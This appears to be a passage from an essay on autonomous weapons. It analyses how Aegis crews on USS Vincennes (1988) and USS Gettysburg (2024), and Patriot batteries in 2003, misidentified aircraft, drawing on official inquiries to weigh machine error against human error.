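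1. **When Aegis and Patriot misidentified aircraft, what went wrong?** Arkin's case is stronger if the sensors supplied good information and people misread it. The critics' case is stronger if the machine supplied a wrong identification and people had little chance to correct it.
2. **How rare must errors be, and can tests show that they are that rare?** The American directive depends on an affirmative answer to the second half. So does Schmitt's argument that commanders may one day have to prefer the machine.
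3. **How well does automatic target recognition work outside its test conditions?** Sharkey and Human Rights Watch expect it to fail in unfamiliar situations. The ICRC's limits on place and time would help only if commanders can tell in advance which situations are familiar.
4. **Does combining more sensors prevent misidentification?** Arkin expects machines to benefit from taking in more information than a person can. This will not happen if the sensors share the same blind spot, or if the computer combines reports about different objects.
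5. **Can sensors tell civilians and protected objects from lawful targets?** If the difference often lies in facts that no sensor can detect, better software will not find it, and the case for confining autonomous weapons to objects such as tanks and missiles becomes much stronger.
6. **Do human operators catch the machine's mistakes?** Nearly everyone in the debate relies on human supervision somewhere. If operators usually accept what the machine tells them, a rule that keeps a person in charge protects civilians less than it appears to, and Lewis's idea of using software to check people becomes more attractive.

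## Aegis: the airliner shot down in 1988 and the Navy jet shot down in 2024

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The crew believed the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter. On 22 December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down a US Navy F/A-18F over the Red Sea after its crew mistook the jet for a cruise missile. The Vincennes case bears more directly on whether a weapon system can tell civilians from military targets, because it was an attack on civilians and the Gettysburg case was fratricide.

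Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the American inquiry into the 1988 attack. The ship's tapes recorded what its radar and IFF picked up, second by second, and most of the buttons its operators pressed. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares these recordings with the crew's testimony, and the two conflict on the most important points.

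### The fight with the gunboats

American warships were in the Persian Gulf to protect tankers during the Iran-Iraq War. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft attacked one of them, USS Stark, by mistake, and commanders then made clear that captains did not have to wait to be shot at. By early July 1988 the Vincennes had received warnings of a possible Iranian attack over the 4 July holiday. Iran had also moved at least one F-14 to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that fighters and airliners shared.

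At about 9:45 that morning, Iranian time, gunboats fired near the Vincennes's helicopter. The cruiser and a frigate, USS Elmer Montgomery, pursued the boats and opened fire at 10:13. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the report that the Iranians had started the fight. A critical article published by the U.S. Naval Institute, a professional association, gives a different account. The helicopter's pilot admitted under oath that he had flown within two or three miles of the boats, closer than his orders allowed. The Vincennes had entered Iranian waters by about 10:10, and according to its own data, the boats turned towards it only at 10:12. By then its captain, Will Rogers, had already reported that they were closing and received permission to fire.

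The dispute matters because the fight shaped how the crew saw the airliner. An aircraft approaching from a military airfield looked like reinforcement for the boats. The fight also took up most of Rogers's attention, and he relied on an officer beside him for the air picture. While Flight 655 was in the air, one of the ship's two main guns jammed, and the ship made a hard turn at 30 knots so that the other could fire. Books and loose equipment fell from the desks in the combat information centre, where the crew watched their screens.

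### Seven minutes

The airliner took off at 10:17, 27 minutes late. Distances in the table are from the Vincennes, in nautical miles (1.85 kilometres each).

| Time | What the ship's tapes show | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 miles, 900 feet, Mode 3 code 6760 | An operator labels the track "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 10:18 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet; the track number changes from 4474 to 4131 | The identification supervisor checks the airline timetable |
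| 10:19 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | The ship sends its first warning, on a military frequency |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, still only Mode 3 | The identification supervisor announces a possible F-14 |
| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship reports an F-14 to headquarters; one officer calls out that it may be a commercial aircraft |
| 10:22 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Rogers holds fire |
| 10:23 | 16 to 14 miles, 11,230 to 12,000 feet | Rogers hears that the aircraft is descending |
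| 10:24 | 12 miles and 12,370 feet, then 8 miles and 13,500 feet at impact | Rogers turns the firing key at 10:24:05; the first missile leaves at 10:24:22 and hits at 10:24:43 |

The "assumed enemy" label came from a standing order that covered every track starting in Iran, including the ten airline departures scheduled from Bandar Abbas that day. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, afterwards promised to correct the order.

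Rogers told headquarters in Bahrain that he would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. Headquarters agreed, provided he warned the aircraft first, but had no usable data link to check his report. At 20 miles he waited because the ship had detected no radar emissions from the aircraft. By 10 miles he thought he could wait no longer, because his missiles became less effective inside that distance.

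### The stray code and the unanswered warnings

Flight 655 sent only one code, 6760 in Mode 3, from take-off to impact. Military aircraft also use Mode 3, so the code did not show whether the plane was civilian or military. A Mode 2 reply with the code 1100 convinced the ship's crew that the plane was an Iranian F-14. Mode 2 is a military mode, and American intelligence had linked code 1100 to Iranian F-14s.

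The Mode 2 reading came from a separate display, the remote control indicator, which showed replies from whatever area its operator had set. The Aegis computer never attached a Mode 2 reply to the airliner's track. The identification supervisor selected the airliner as it left the runway and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen moved with the aircraft, but the area the indicator covered stayed over Bandar Abbas, because an operator had to move it by hand. The weather that morning also carried radio signals much farther than usual over the sea, so the reply could have come from a military aircraft parked at the airfield. Fogarty concluded that the supervisor had attributed another aircraft's reply to the airliner.

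Two other operators remembered seeing the same code. But several also remembered a Mode 3 code of 6675, which does not appear in the recorded data for the track, so their memories are weak evidence. A small hardware fault may also have contributed. A routine check that month found no output from one of the 16 phase shifters in the ship's IFF antenna. The inquiry thought the effect insignificant but accepted that it could cause occasional stray detections from other directions.

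The Vincennes and a second frigate, USS Sides, sent nine warnings and received no answer. Five went out on the military distress frequency, which airliners do not answer, according to the task force's briefing for arriving ships. The other four went out on the civilian distress frequency, but most did not clearly identify the aircraft being warned. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, the only unmistakable warning came from the Sides about 40 seconds before the launch. Crowe blamed the pilot for not monitoring the frequency. Fogarty was more understanding, because the pilot was busy with the climb and had to talk to two control centres. The ships could not easily call those controllers, because each had only one radio for civilian frequencies and kept it on the distress channel. The silence was therefore poor evidence of hostility, much like a missing IFF reply.

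### Why the crew thought the airliner was descending

Rogers received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 miles away, at roughly 10:23:45. He then heard that it was descending and gaining speed, and he turned the firing key about 20 seconds later. Both the ship's radar and the airliner's own altitude signal show that the aircraft climbed continuously.

Most of the false reports came from the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who broke in on a crowded voice circuit whenever he could because he feared the others were forgetting about the aircraft. Three colleagues also believed the aircraft was descending, though they may just have heard him say so. His own console would have shown its altitude rising. Fogarty called in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who attributed the error to scenario fulfilment, meaning that once the coordinator was sure he was watching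 an F-14 attack, he unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief.

Scenario fulfilment explains why nobody checked the false reports. The officer advising Rogers had the correct altitude on his console but passed on the false reports anyway. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. But scenario fulfilment is too flexible to explain the error itself, because it could explain almost any mistake that made the aircraft seem more threatening and does not predict which wrong numbers the crew would report.

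The U.S. Department of Defense report also mentions a simpler possibility, that the coordinator confused altitude with range or called out ranges that others took for altitudes. The numbers fit this explanation well. According to Crist, the coordinator reported a descent of 1,000 feet per mile, and the coordinator remembered the aircraft being at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away. Someone who mistakes range in miles for altitude in thousands of feet will think any approaching aircraft is descending 1,000 feet per mile, even if it is climbing.

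### The track number

Rogers has a different explanation, which depends on how the ships numbered their tracks. The ships shared tracks over a data network called Link 11, and each had its own block of numbers to assign. The Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474, from its own block, while the Sides reported the same aircraft as 4131. The Vincennes's computer recognised that both tracks were one aircraft and automatically replaced its own number with the Sides's, without alerting the operators.

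The number 4474 was now free. At 10:21 the British destroyer HMS Manchester joined the network and reported a friendly strike aircraft, more than 100 miles away over the Gulf of Oman, under that number. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, gives Rogers's account of what followed. The aircraft was an American A-6 attack jet, which was descending and accelerating as it checked in with its controllers. As the airliner neared 20 miles, Rogers asked, "What is 4474 doing?" An operator typed the number into a keypad instead of selecting the symbol on the screen, and read out the A-6's height and speed.

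Fogarty's timeline supports part of this. At 10:22 somebody on the Vincennes called up track 4474 for five seconds. The display would have shown an altitude of 11,900 feet and a speed of 448 knots. Several of the crew remembered the supposed F-14 flying at 445 or 450 knots, but the airliner never flew that fast and was doing 383 knots when the missile hit. One operator remembered the aircraft at 12,000 feet when it was 25 miles away, though the airliner was then at 8,400 feet, and remembered it descending soon afterwards. Someone who read 11,900 feet from the wrong track and then looked back at the airliner, at 9,000 or 10,000 feet, would have seen what looked like a descent.

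There are also good reasons for doubt. The same display gave a range of 110 miles and a bearing to the south-east, which should have alerted anyone who read the whole line. The system dropped track 4474 forty seconds after the look-up, so the track was gone by 10:23:40 at the latest, just before the false reports reached Rogers. The information coordinator, who reported the descent most insistently, recalled that the number had changed while the aircraft was still more than 30 miles away, so he may have known about the change at the time. There is no proof that whoever looked up 4474 told anyone the result. Rogers had ordered the attack, so he had an obvious interest in an explanation that involved the machine.

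Dotterway tested Rogers's account statistically. In the recorded data, altitude and range have a correlation of only −0.29 with the 4474 reading, but −0.997 without it. She took this as support for his account and concluded that stress had mattered less than the Navy thought. The calculation confirms that the reading belonged to a second aircraft, which was already clear from the range and bearing, but it cannot show that the reading misled anyone. A later article from the same school, *The Vincennes incident*, more cautiously calls the mix-up "one possible explanation".

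The trouble was with track number 4474, which referred to two aircraft one after the other. Fogarty ruled out a "track crossover" because another track number, 4131, never referred to two aircraft at the same time, which is correct but doesn't address the reuse of 4474.

No single explanation covers all the evidence. The reused track number best explains the remembered speed and the early impression of a descent. Confusion between range and altitude best explains the last reports, the ones Rogers acted on. Expectation explains why several people with the correct figures in front of them did not notice either error. Rogers told Dotterway that the track number was only one piece of the puzzle.

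### Did Aegis work well?

Fogarty said Aegis had performed excellently and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. Crowe agreed that it had performed as designed. They seem right about the sensors, because the radar tracked the airliner accurately from the runway until the missile hit, and the IFF receiver read the airliner's code correctly.

But the design was part of the problem. The large screens in front of the captain could not display altitude as it changed, so the crew had to compare successive numbers on a small console readout to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. One screen showed the airliner's 20-mile-wide air corridor as a single line, drawn slightly out of place. Rogers thought it suspicious that the aircraft was three or four miles off the centre line, although it was well inside the corridor. The computer changed track numbers without alerting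 the crew, and the IFF indicator did not follow the aircraft that its operator had selected.

The inquiry effectively admitted this in its recommendations. Fogarty asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens and to find a way to make the IFF indicator follow the selected track. Crowe wanted the displays to indicate "ascending" or "descending" and to separate crucial information from the rest. Neither asked for an alert when a track number changed.

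Aegis also did less of the identifying than its reputation suggests. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify an aircraft's type, and the radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. The one automatic identification rule the inquiry describes applied to tracks above 55,000 feet moving faster than 1,150 knots, and the airliner was far lower and slower. People applied the "assumed enemy" label and decided that the aircraft was an F-14. In the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, by contrast, the software itself produced the wrong classification.

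The Sides, 18 miles away, had its own radar and shared the Vincennes's tracks. Its captain, David Carlson, also heard that the aircraft was an F-14, but judged it no threat because it was climbing, fairly slow and not using its radar, and because no F-14 had ever attacked a ship. Good data could therefore lead to a good decision even though the aircraft had been misidentified. Comparing the two captains is not quite fair to Rogers, since the Sides was not fighting gunboats and the aircraft was not flying straight at it.

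Carlson did not object over the radio. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, he said he had assumed an Aegis cruiser must have information he did not. Some of his crew had meanwhile recognised the code as an airliner's. Two of them said they had reported this to the officer in charge of the watch, who did not remember hearing it. The reputation of Aegis did harm here by discouraging an experienced officer from challenging a mistake that the system itself had not made.

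It is uncertain whether better displays would have saved the airliner. Crist thought the last report that the airliner was descending may have been decisive. Crowe doubted it, because an unidentified aircraft that came from a military airfield, ignored warnings and flew straight at the ship would have looked dangerous even while climbing. The inquiry identified a wider problem, which was that naval weapons "can reach further and often react more quickly than sensors can evaluate".

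### The Gettysburg, 2024

In December 2024 the Gettysburg directed air defence for the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman and its escorts, which were fighting the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. The Navy released its inquiry a year later, with names and many of the conclusions blacked out. The fullest account is TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

The Truman's jets attacked Houthi targets on the evening of the shootdown. The Houthis responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the Americans had expected. American forces shot down two of each, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to air defence, which surprised the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges. When the jets returned to land on the Truman, the Gettysburg's watch team believed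 that all friendly aircraft were already on deck.

Several systems should have corrected that belief. The ship's IFF had been failing intermittently for weeks. It sometimes displayed out-of-date replies, showed no Mode 5 replies, or failed to match replies to tracks in the network ships use to combine their radar data. Link 16, over which friendly aircraft broadcast their positions, had also been unreliable, and Marine Corps Times reports that it was down for about three hours that evening. The Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before firing. The radar plane overhead was also having radar trouble.

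The watch had also just changed. The new operators did not know the IFF was faulty, according to The Washington Times (2025), and the returning jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts. The inquiry blamed "expectation and false belief" that the IFF and Link 16 were working.

An example with invented numbers shows why this mattered. Suppose that nine in ten unidentified tracks near a carrier are friendly, that enemies never send a valid reply, and that a working IFF misses one friendly aircraft in fifty. A track with no reply then has only a 15 per cent chance of being friendly. If a fault makes the IFF miss half of all friendly aircraft, the chance rises to 82 per cent. The screen looks the same in both cases, so an operator who has not heard about the fault will wrongly conclude that the track is probably an enemy.

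The Gettysburg fired two missiles within about a minute. The first hit an F/A-18F Super Hornet that had been refuelling other jets, just after its two crew members ejected. Both survived. The second missile turned towards another Super Hornet that was on its way to land. The pilot lit the afterburners and held off ejecting for one more second, and the missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the jet. The Gettysburg had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

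Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio. At about the same time, the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly markings on what others had labelled a cruise missile. Although people in the strike group could evidently see that something was wrong, the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

The inquiry blamed Hodges and found his decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent" given the information available to him. It said that he had little grasp of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. But it also said that action at several levels could have prevented the shootdown. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the preceding 45 days with the strike group and had taken no part in planning that day's attack. The Navy removed Hodges from command in January 2025. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, wrote that he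 too had failed to assess how much risk had built up.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the official summary, blames poor integration in training, a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion in the group. It does not mention the IFF. But a Navy officer who briefed reporters the same day said the IFF's failure to work properly with other systems "was not just a cruiser issue" and existed "across the board". According to TWZ, the Navy had by then spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives. The officer said the software repairs were still under way. A crew can reasonably be blamed for not passing on a known fault, but not for a software defect that affected much of the fleet.

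### Machine or crew

The Aegis system on the Vincennes had nearly all the right information. Its data showed the airliner climbing at a moderate speed and sending a single Mode 3 code, but the captain heard reports of a fighter diving at him and sending a military code. This supports Arkin's view that a machine free of fear and expectation could do better. But such a machine would also have needed better orders than the crew had. A program that treated every unidentified track from Iran as an enemy, and fired at any that ignored warnings and came within 10 miles, would have shot down the airliner even with perfectly accurate data.

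The Gettysburg case is much less encouraging for automation. The crew believed that the jets were missiles, and the IFF equipment was not reliably identifying them as friendly. A program that relied on the same IFF display would also have had unknown contacts approaching a carrier under attack. It might have done better by checking whether the IFF was working properly, or by comparing the tracks with the carrier's landing schedule. The inquiry found "multiple data points" that should have shown the jets to be friendly, which a better program or a better-informed crew could have used.

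Some of the evidence needed to divide the blame in the Vincennes case between the machine and the crew is probably lost. The false reports travelled over internal voice circuits, which are not in the inquiry's list of recorded circuits. A recording would show who first said that the aircraft was descending, and whether this followed the look-up of track 4474. Fogarty's analysts also could not recover what Rogers and his two closest advisers had done at their consoles, so nobody knows which track they had selected. A simulator experiment could still help. If crews reported a descent only when the old track number had been reused, the machine would deserve more of the blame, but if they did so just as often without the reuse, their expectations would be the more likely cause. The Navy's research on decision aids after 1988 addressed the related problem of what a crew under pressure needs to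 see.

The most useful evidence about the Gettysburg would be the raw IFF data for the three jets. If their replies reached the ship but the software failed to attach them to the tracks, the crew had a misleading picture. If the ship's screens showed friendly markings before it fired, the crew missed them. Records from other ships would also help, because more than 30 American warships took part in the Red Sea fighting and the IFF fault affected more than one of them. If the other crews often saw friendly jets marked as unknown but caught the mistake before firing, the difference lay mainly in the Gettysburg's crew and preparation. If they rarely had the problem, the condition of the Gettysburg's equipment probably mattered more.

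## Patriot: the two allied jets shot down in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 22 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. The first error was in the Patriot software, which reported enemy missiles where there were none, and the crews trusted it. The crew of the Vincennes, by contrast, misread or ignored mostly correct data from Aegis.

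Both shootdowns were mainly errors of classification. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, notes that Patriot had no air defence role in that war. It was there to stop tactical ballistic missiles, and it could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. If a battery had recognised either jet as an aircraft, it would normally not have fired, even without knowing whose jet it was.

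### The loss of the Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time, the Tornado, serial number ZG710, was returning from a mission over Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, the second of a pair. Its encrypted IFF, Mode 4, had worked when ground crew tested it before the engines started. A British missile unit that regularly checked the IFF of departing aircraft had logged no fault, and the navigator checked the switches at the proper times in flight. But the Ministry of Defence inquiry found no firm evidence that the jet answered any query during the mission. It concluded that the IFF had failed without the crew knowing, most likely because it had lost power.

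The Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The crew therefore knew little about which friendly aircraft were nearby. According to the inquiry, this isolation might also explain why the battery lacked the Mode 1 codes, which all coalition aircraft were using. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning only that the battery was working alone.

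The pilot had just begun his descent when Patriot's computer compared the jet's flight profile with its criteria for anti-radiation missiles. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many types of these missiles available around the world, and the Tornado met them. The crew's screen showed the jet as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The system sent an IFF query and received no reply. The rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence, and they did. Their missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet and killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

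It is unclear how long the crew had to decide whether to fire. The British inquiry reported about one minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army study of how people and the system worked together, reported less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different things, such as the time from the symbol's first appearance and the time left once firing became urgent. The crew might have had time in a minute, but not in ten seconds, to ask the neighbouring battery whether any friendly jets were due.

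In the MIT thesis *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy (2013) sets the jet's timeline beside the battery's and applies a theory that accidents usually happen because the people or computers controlling a process misunderstand what is happening in it. The theory fits both crews, since the airmen mistakenly believed that their IFF was working and the soldiers mistakenly believed that a missile was coming. Each crew could have corrected the other in a few words, but they had no direct way to talk.

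### What would have prevented the shot

The inquiry named eight contributory factors and did not rank them.

| Factor | What the inquiry found |
|---|---|
| Classification criteria | They covered missiles from all over the world, when they should have fitted the known Iraqi threat |
| Rules of engagement | They did not stop a crew from firing at a friendly aircraft that the system had classified as a missile |
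| Firing doctrine and training | Crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had little practice in recognising false alarms |
| Isolated battery | The crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace, which would probably have helped them recognise a friendly jet with a broken IFF |
| Patriot's IFF procedures | The battery had no Mode 1 codes |
| The Tornado's IFF | It had a fault that the crew did not know about |
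| Routes and airspace control | Planners had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries or the likely arcs of their missiles |
| Instructions to aircrew | The guidance on flying without IFF was misleading |

A working Mode 4 transponder is the change most likely to have saved the Tornado. The inquiry stated without qualification that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the launch. It also found that if the Patriot crew had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

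The case for the Mode 1 codes is weaker. The inquiry concluded that their absence made the accident more likely, but they could have helped only if the Tornado could still reply in Mode 1. If a power failure had disabled the whole transponder, the battery would have received no reply in either mode.

A working transponder would have been the surest protection for this flight, but in a war with tens of thousands of flights, some transponders will always fail. Narrower criteria or a short wait would protect later flights better, because they would also cover aircraft whose transponders had failed. But if a real anti-radiation missile had been coming, the battery could have lost its radar and perhaps some of its crew by waiting, and the soldiers could not tell whether the missile was real. In Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, Larry Lewis argues, much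 as Arkin does, that unmanned systems could exercise "tactical patience", but a Patriot battery has a crew to protect.

The British could fix only their own procedures and equipment, because the US Army controlled the Patriot criteria, firing doctrine and crew training. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended an IFF check between every aircraft and a control authority after take-off, and a cockpit warning for every way the Tornado's IFF could fail.

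### An American jet attacks a Patriot battery

Between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16, according to *Patriot-Plane Postmortem* (2003). The F-16 fired on the battery. CBS News counted this as one of three known cases in which Patriot had failed to tell friend from enemy, but the F-16's pilot also mistook the battery for an enemy missile system, according to the Defense Science Board.

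Like the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, the pilot had weak evidence of an enemy and a strong reason to fire first. A radar that locks on to an aircraft may be about to guide a missile towards it, so waiting for better evidence could have been fatal. The incident also shows that better Patriot software would have removed only some of the danger, since other American forces could misidentify Patriot as well.

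### The loss of the F/A-18

Eleven days after the Tornado was shot down, Lieutenant Nathan White was returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk in one of two Navy F/A-18s. Near Karbala, in central Iraq, a Patriot missile hit his jet and killed him. Published accounts differ on what the crews saw and who decided to fire.

In Hawley's 2017 account, commanders wanted a second look at each target before the system fired, because of the loss of the Tornado. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that the computer could select a target but nothing could launch. On 2 April the system produced a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later traced to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in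 automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired.

The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer type of Patriot missile that destroys its target by hitting it and uses its own seeker for the final approach. The seeker searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and found White's jet instead. Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18.

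The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises a different account from US Central Command, which ran the war. One Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which labelled the jet's path a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the threat was real, and the command centre ordered two missiles launched.

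These versions differ on whether Patriot misidentified the jet itself or fired at a false track and hit a jet that happened to be nearby. Hawley's version explains how a fighter could look like a much faster ballistic missile, which Central Command did not explain, but Central Command's version better explains why the crews were so sure. Both could be partly right. If interference had created similar false tracks at both batteries, the second report would have seemed to confirm the first without adding any evidence.

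The accounts are harder to reconcile on the launch. One describes an order to fire two missiles, and another describes an order to make launchers ready. Military analysts at CNA gave another version in 2019, quoted by Brookings, in which the system recommended firing and an operator approved "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers violated standard launch procedures, but the official summary did not explain how.

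Hawley is a valuable source because he had studied the classified inquiry reports. But he published his account of the phantom track almost 14 years after the event, and in his 2007 study he wrote only that the system misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of these incidents. The false track is the most plausible explanation of the original error, but the published evidence is not enough to tell whether a person or the computer started the launch.

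If Hawley is right about the launch, the precaution taken after the first accident helped to cause the second. Commanders had added a human check by using a switch for a purpose it was not designed for. Its operator had to remember which mode every battery was in while he thought a missile was about to land. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and attributed it to hindsight. Central Command announced that it would not discipline anyone.

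### Nine missiles and two jets

Patriot did its main job well. According to the Defense Science Board, it engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Other sensors confirmed that eight of the interceptions succeeded, and the ninth probably did too. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

The Iraqi missiles were relatively slow and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight, so they were easier to hit. But their short range left little time, and fear of chemical warheads meant that crews had to intercept them high up and over large areas. Patriot did better against them than prewar tests had suggested. The new PAC-3 version had destroyed its target in only two of seven attempts in operational testing, according to *Patriot-Plane Postmortem*. Most of the wartime interceptions, however, used the older PAC-2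 missile.

American units fired in 11 engagements, nine against missiles and two against allied jets. Fratricides were therefore 18 per cent of engagements, which Hawley calls unacceptable. This percentage is a rough measure because there were so few engagements (the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 2 to 52 per cent) and because it depends on how many missiles Iraq fired. If Iraq had fired 90 and Patriot had made the same two mistakes, the share would have been about 2 per cent, even though the software would have been no better at recognising jets.

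The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls, the first being that Mode 4 IFF "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. As on the Gettysburg, IFF failed so often that a missing reply was weak evidence that an aircraft was hostile, yet Patriot's criteria counted the missing reply against the Tornado.

The board also found that Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar planes did not share a common picture of the sky. They lacked the communication links and often the ability to work out which tracks belonged to the same object, though military planners tended to assume that these systems routinely exchanged data and matched one another's tracks. A Patriot battery could be "very much alone", and some had only a weak connection even to their own battalion.

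The remaining shortfall was in how Patriot worked. Its software, displays and procedures were suited to the heavy missile attack that was expected, in which a crew has no time to question each target. In 30 days, the crews met only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. The design was dangerous in these conditions because almost everything in the sky was friendly. The board wanted more control for operators and safe corridors for returning aircraft.

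### Errors the Army had already seen

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who ran the Army's air defence centre, asked for a study of the human side of the shootdowns. He described a Patriot operator's day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley and his colleagues spent that summer and autumn reading the inquiry documents, interviewing people and watching crews train.

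They found that operational tests before the war had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. The developers had not fully corrected this in the software, and the crews' training and procedures included no information about it. The developers had assumed that operators would catch the mistakes, but nobody had tested whether they could.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army took Patriot's apparent success against Scuds as proof that the system could be trusted, and its crews continued to believe that Patriot would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon testing, pointed out in *Patriot-Plane Postmortem* that coalition forces controlled the skies, so almost any aircraft over Iraq had to be American or British. This fact did not help crews who trusted Patriot's classification, because they did not suspect that the "missile" on their screen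 might be an aircraft.

Training made such doubts less likely. Crews practised set routines, and units judged them on how well they performed them. The Army's inquiry concluded that Patriot was too deadly for crews with such limited training. The Army also often put inexperienced soldiers in the most important positions. Hawley sees the result as automation bias, an unwarranted reliance on the machine, but he blames the crews least because they did what the Army had taught them to do.

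Part of the problem went back to the 1970s. One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. No airliners or friendly fighters fly there, and in a nuclear war a mistaken launch would have been a minor concern. Patriot operates much lower, among aircraft of every kind. Early studies found the automatic mode unsuitable against aircraft because it handled ambiguous cases badly, and the Army's first instructions, in 1984, were not to use it. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot had to stop ballistic missiles. Near misses with friendly aircraft were reported in that war too, but only anecdotally.

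In an unpublished 1992 paper, Hawley warned against relying on automatic mode. One of the Army's investigators told him that it had "predicted everything that happened". He therefore has a personal interest in this explanation, and it is easy to fit a general warning about automation to an accident afterwards. He admits that his field is much better at predicting what kinds of error will occur than when or how often they will. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also criticised the training of crews to trust the system, so the finding does not depend on his judgement alone.

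The role of human error can also be overstated. Better-trained soldiers might have questioned the symbol on the screen, but it should not have been there. According to the Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, Coyle called the radar "excellent" and said it ought to be able to tell an aeroplane from a missile, but he wondered whether the software used the radar's information properly. The British finding about broad criteria suggests that his suspicion was justified in the Tornado's case. The radar had tracked a real aircraft, and the software's definition of "missile" was loose enough to include it.

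This is better evidence for critics of autonomous weapons than the Vincennes case, because the machine was wrong and people had little chance to correct it. But it does not show that every machine would have failed, since narrower criteria might have spared the Tornado with existing technology. Nobody adjusted the criteria for Iraq before the war, although the tests had already revealed the general weakness.

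### Who may fire

The quickest change after Patriot shot down the F/A-18 came from the Air Force, which has operational control of Army Patriot units. It withdrew their authority to fire even in self-defence, so each shot needed specific permission. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for this, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. The restriction worked in the sense that Patriot shot down no more allied jets in that war. Luckily, no more ballistic missiles came either, or the restriction would have been much less popular. The Air Force still held the authority to approve shots when Hawley wrote in 2017.

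Engineers also replaced the risky use of standby with a control called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in another article, *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). When it is on, an operator must explicitly consent before the system engages a track, so launchers can stay ready without the computer firing them on its own. This would have prevented the misunderstanding in Hawley's account of the F/A-18. It would not necessarily have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot crew chose to fire on it.

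The Army's later rules have a similar gap. Under the Army manual that Brookings quotes, crews may engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, "to reduce the risk of fratricide". They may use either mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and according to the manual they typically use automatic. The manual-mode rule protects an aircraft only if Patriot has recognised it as an aircraft. Patriot had classified both the Tornado and the F/A-18 as missiles, so the rule would not have applied to either. If the Army's more recent decision to stop using automatic mode covers missiles too, it closes the gap but slows reactions to real attacks.

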